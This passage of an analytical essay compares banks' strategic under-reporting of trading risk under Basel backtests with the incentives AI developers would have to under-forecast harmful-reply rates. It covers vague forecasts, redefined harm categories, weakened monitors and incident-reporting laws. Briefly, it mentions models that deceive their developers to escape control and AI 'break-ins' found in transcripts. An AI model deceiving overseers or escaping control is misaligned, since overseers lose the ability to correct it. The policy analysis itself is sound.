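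The low exception rates also have more innocent explanations. The banks' results included fees, which offset trading losses. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the exception rate rose to about 1%, though the rates at the three most cautious banks hardly changed. Some banks also added up the VaRs of separate portfolios, as if all the portfolios would have their worst day together. Regulations required simple addition when banks combined separate VaRs, so supervisors caused some of the excess in the totals.

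### Banks with too many

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines what happens when a bank runs short of capital, and covers 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model would have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

Within those periods, when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all of them. Just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the increase was 4.35 exceptions. Begley and colleagues conclude that banks' risk figures are least informative when they matter most.

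A bank that had taken more risk would have reported a higher VaR, so extra risk alone can't explain the extra exceptions. But a bank with a bad model might lose money, and therefore equity, and then have more exceptions because its model was still bad. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green, while a bank with four to eight will probably face extra scrutiny anyway and has less to lose from another exception. Banks in the higher group averaged 2.38 exceptions the next quarter, against 0.28 in the lower group.

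That gap is suggestive, but the higher group contains only 24 observations, and exceptions cluster even at banks that report honestly. After adjusting for the bank, the quarter and the bank's equity, the difference falls to a little over one exception. Reported VaR also responded less to recent market volatility when a bank had less equity, which is better evidence of intent because it is what would happen if the bank were choosing convenient assumptions.

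*Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, a later study by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examined the risk models of 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and found that permitted modelling choices could lower reported risk by 10% to 50%. Outside volatile periods, the lower figures didn't lead to frequent exceptions, so the backtest usually gave banks no reason to avoid those choices. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make conservative choices.

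One of the study's results fits less well, because banks with little equity more often scaled up a one-day VaR instead of calculating the ten-day figure directly, and the study associates scaling with higher reported risk. Still, the forthcoming journal version, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (2026), adds that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting less of it.

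### What a low forecast costs a bank

The studies reach opposite conclusions mainly because capital is sometimes cheap and sometimes scarce. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $30 million, but it reports $24 million for a year and then returns to honest reporting. Begley and colleagues estimate roughly this 20% understatement for a bank with one standard deviation less equity than a truthful one. The calculation below uses the 1996 multipliers and assumes that daily results are normally distributed and that the whole penalty arrives in the second year.

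| | Honest report | Low report in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in year 1 | $90 million | $72 million |
| Expected exceptions in year 1 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Chance of reaching the yellow zone or worse | 10.8% | 89.5% |
| Expected multiplier in year 2 | 3.05 | 3.67 |
| Expected capital in year 2 | $91.5 million | $110.1 million |

If the bank underreports its risk, it avoids holding $18 million of capital in the first year but expects to hold about $19 million extra in the second. If capital costs 10% in both years, the saving and the penalty nearly cancel, and the nuisance of extra scrutiny should deter the bank from underreporting. If capital costs 20% in the first year and 10% in the second, the bank saves $3.6 million and expects to pay only $1.9 million.

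A bank's incentive to be overly cautious also depends on the price of capital. Reporting $36 million would almost eliminate the bank's risk of leaving the green zone, but at 10% a year the extra capital would cost $1.8 million. That is worthwhile only if the bank expects yellow-zone scrutiny to cost more than about $15 million. The extra capital costs much less for a bank that already has more than it needs, so such a bank can afford to be cautious in good years.

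*Testing backtesting* (Lucas, 1998) predicted the under-reporting before the data existed. It modelled a bank's choice under the Basel rules and found a strong incentive to underestimate risk unless supervisors set much higher penalties. As the arithmetic above shows, the incentive exists because the penalty multipliers do little more than cancel the error, restoring roughly the right amount of capital. After the first year, a bank that reported $24 million every year would expect to hold about $88 million, slightly less than an honest bank, for as long as its supervisor let it keep the model.

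In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) also concludes that the penalties are too weak. Banks with more past exceptions were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. After a 2013 rule change meant to better capture American banks' market risk, under-reporting rose by 50% and reported risk fell by 35%.

### The same choice for an AI developer

A cautious forecast delays an AI developer's release instead of tying up its capital. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model will give more than 20 harmful replies per 100,000. A regulator makes any developer that forecasts a limit above 15 wait two months and add safeguards. The developer could release at once by publishing a limit of 12 instead of 20, though it privately thinks there is a 40% chance that the model will exceed 12.

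If the delay costs $50 million a month, an honest forecast costs the developer $100 million plus 5% of the penalty for an exception, while an optimistic one costs 40% of the penalty. The honest forecast is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $286 million, or $571 million if monitoring would reveal only half of all exceptions. A $1 million fine would equal the cost of about 14 hours of delay. The two thresholds leave out any benefit to the developer from the added safeguards.

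A developer in a close race is like a bank that is short of capital. If each month of delay costs it $200 million, the penalty has to exceed $1.1 billion. The developers with the strongest reasons to rush would then have the least reliable forecasts.

If a high limit causes no delay and requires no safeguards, but exceptions still carry a penalty, the developer's best choice is a limit so high that no plausible model would exceed it. Banks are discouraged from doing this because a higher VaR immediately requires them to hold more capital. An AI regulator would need a similar deterrent, such as a rule that higher limits automatically require stronger safeguards.

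### How developers could avoid exceptions

The easiest way to avoid an exception is to publish a vague forecast such as "very low". A regulator could refuse such forecasts and treat a missing number as an exception.

Developers could also exaggerate the danger. Chan warns that if regulators penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, developers will have a strong incentive to overestimate what their models can do. Exaggerated warnings soon lose their value, because regulators can't tell which models need attention if developers call every model dangerous.

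Chan suggests that the regulator could judge a developer's reasoning as well as its forecast, and mark down estimates based on faulty or vague arguments. This would work from the first release, but it relies on the expert judgement that a backtest was supposed to supplement. He also suggests penalising consistent overestimation across many predictions. Detecting it takes a long record, since a developer with accurate 95% limits has a 36% chance of no exceptions in 20 forecasts. The developer could also game the count by publishing 76 limits that are far too loose and four that are far too tight, which would give it the expected four exceptions in 80. A proper scoring rule applied to its actual probabilities would expose this.

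Penalising excessive caution may be worthwhile in itself. Ewerhart, an economist who modelled the same problem in banking, found that regulators might improve efficiency by discouraging overly conservative reports, especially from banks with a history of low capital.

Narrow categories are harder to police. Suppose the limit for "working help with a cyberattack" is 12 per 100,000 and the real rate is 15. If the developer decides that incomplete attack code doesn't count, and this removes a third of the cases, the reported rate falls to 10 and the exception disappears. The regulator could choose the categories itself and add a catch-all category for other serious harms. But even detailed rules can leave firms a lot of discretion, as banks' modelling choices show.

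Weaker monitoring achieves the same result with less effort. If the real rate were 15, a monitor that missed a quarter of harmful replies would report about 11, which is under the limit. In a comparable case, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and the day's trading, which can lead supervisors to accept bad models. Accountants and auditors check banks' daily profits, but a developer often runs the only monitor. Outsiders could check that monitor by planting known cases in the data.

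A developer could also disclose incidents slowly or avoid looking for them. If the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers an incident, a company can avoid the deadline by never searching its transcripts. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins because it looked for them, and a badly designed penalty would have given it a reason not to look.

One remedy is to give developers a smaller penalty if they report their own incidents. Begley and colleagues cite work by Kaplow and Shavell on offenders who report themselves in return for a smaller but certain punishment. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an incident and the penalty for hiding it is $100 million, a developer does better by reporting it whenever the penalty for a reported incident is below $30 million. Begley and colleagues warn, based on experience in banking, that such schemes can fail when the offender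 needs the money more now than it will when the punishment comes.

### Who must report incidents now

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that China, the EU, California and South Korea had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a month later.

| Law or code | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
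|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, written to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
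| EU code of practice, which companies can choose to sign | Signatories with such models | The same bodies | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger, and it created a channel for reports from the public. Article 73 of the AI Act will require serious incidents to be reported to national regulators.

These laws would supply only part of the data for a backtest. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control. Anthropic's break-ins probably would not have qualified, since nobody was hurt. None of the laws requires developers to report how many uses went well, so a regulator couldn't calculate an incident rate.

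Neither American law requires a forecast that anyone could score. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but the summaries don't have to include probabilities. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under that rule, a developer's lawyers might well prefer "very low" to a number, since a vague statement is harder to prove false.

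The EU code comes closest to requiring forecasts of model behaviour that a regulator could score. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could score those estimates, but they cover when a company will build a more dangerous model, not how that model will behave, and the company partly controls the timing.

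Wei and Heim explain that a single reporting system may struggle to support both learning and punishment, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them. The American aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. Wei and Heim suggest that regulators pursuing both goals may need separate systems.

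An AI regulator could let developers report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot punish them, and score forecasts using data the regulator collects itself. The score would then have to leave out incidents known only from confidential reports, because developers would soon stop reporting if their reports led to penalties. That omission seems acceptable for near misses, but not for incidents that hurt people outside the company, which developers should still be required to report.

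More sources of incident reports would also help. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study of aircraft hitting wildlife in which at least ten other reporting systems supplemented the main one. When two groups report independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. If a developer reports 40 incidents and its customers report 20, with 10 on both lists, the likely total is about 80 (40 × 20 / 10). The lists contain 50 of these, so both groups missed about 30. This estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents.

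### What the penalty could be

A wider safety margin is the nearest equivalent of the capital multiplier. If a developer's actual rates have averaged 1.5 times its forecasts, the regulator could multiply the next forecasts by 1.5 before deciding which safeguards to require. But a developer that expects this can cut its forecasts by a third to cancel the margin. Banks are similarly tempted, because a bank that understates VaR by $1 million lowers its required capital by $3 million at a multiplier of 3 and by $4 million at 4.

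Requiring more outside testing seems the best response to a first cluster of exceptions. It is harder to cancel, and it produces information as well as costs. An unlucky developer can use the tests to show that its evaluations were sound, and testers can find the mistakes of a careless one. The regulator could keep the requirement until the developer performs well on new predictions, which is one of the conditions Chan suggests for lifting a block on deployment.

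Staged release would bring the consequences of a wrong forecast sooner. The developer might offer a model to 1% of its users, check the first few hundred thousand replies against its published limits, and expand only if the limits hold. An optimistic forecast would then gain the developer a few weeks at most, whereas a bank that under-reports its risk can hold less capital for much of a year. The method works for common misbehaviour but not for rare catastrophes, and a developer can't stage the release of weights that anyone can copy.

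Regulators could also publish the scores without imposing a penalty. With so few releases, even an accurate developer often reaches the amber zone by chance, so a fine would frequently punish bad luck. A developer that doesn't fear a fine has less reason to hide incidents, and others can learn from its published record. The Canadian study was possible only because the banks had published their VaRs and results in their annual reports. Chan similarly suggests that developers start with low-stakes internal prediction exercises.

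If customers, insurers or investors pay attention to published scores, a bad score costs the developer money, so developers will again be tempted to choose easy categories. Without that attention, developers can ignore the scores.

### The case for penalties

Without a penalty for being wrong, a forecast may only justify a release the developer had already decided on. An optimistic forecast lets the developer release the model immediately, while the harm may come later and fall on other people. A developer that forecasts carefully would also be at a disadvantage against one that writes "low" without doing the work. The evidence from banks doesn't show that penalties are pointless, because Lucas and Sizova both argue that the existing ones are too weak. Sizova also finds that better supervision could reduce the problem.

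The Basel Committee defended its imperfect 1996 backtest partly because it preferred the test to a standard "with no incentive features whatsoever". Commenters on its earlier proposal had stressed the need for strong incentives to keep improving banks' risk models, and the Committee thought backtesting offered the best opportunity to provide them.

That defence is weaker for AI, where releases are too few for bad luck to average out. An AI regulator should therefore probably reserve its heaviest penalties for conduct that a developer controls, such as publishing no forecast, changing a category after release, weakening a monitor or hiding an incident. These penalties would have to be large compared with the value of an earlier release, or developers would accept them in order to release sooner. Exceptions themselves would lead to outside testing and slower releases. A developer whose honest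 forecast turned out to be wrong would then lose some time, but far less than it would lose by concealing the error.
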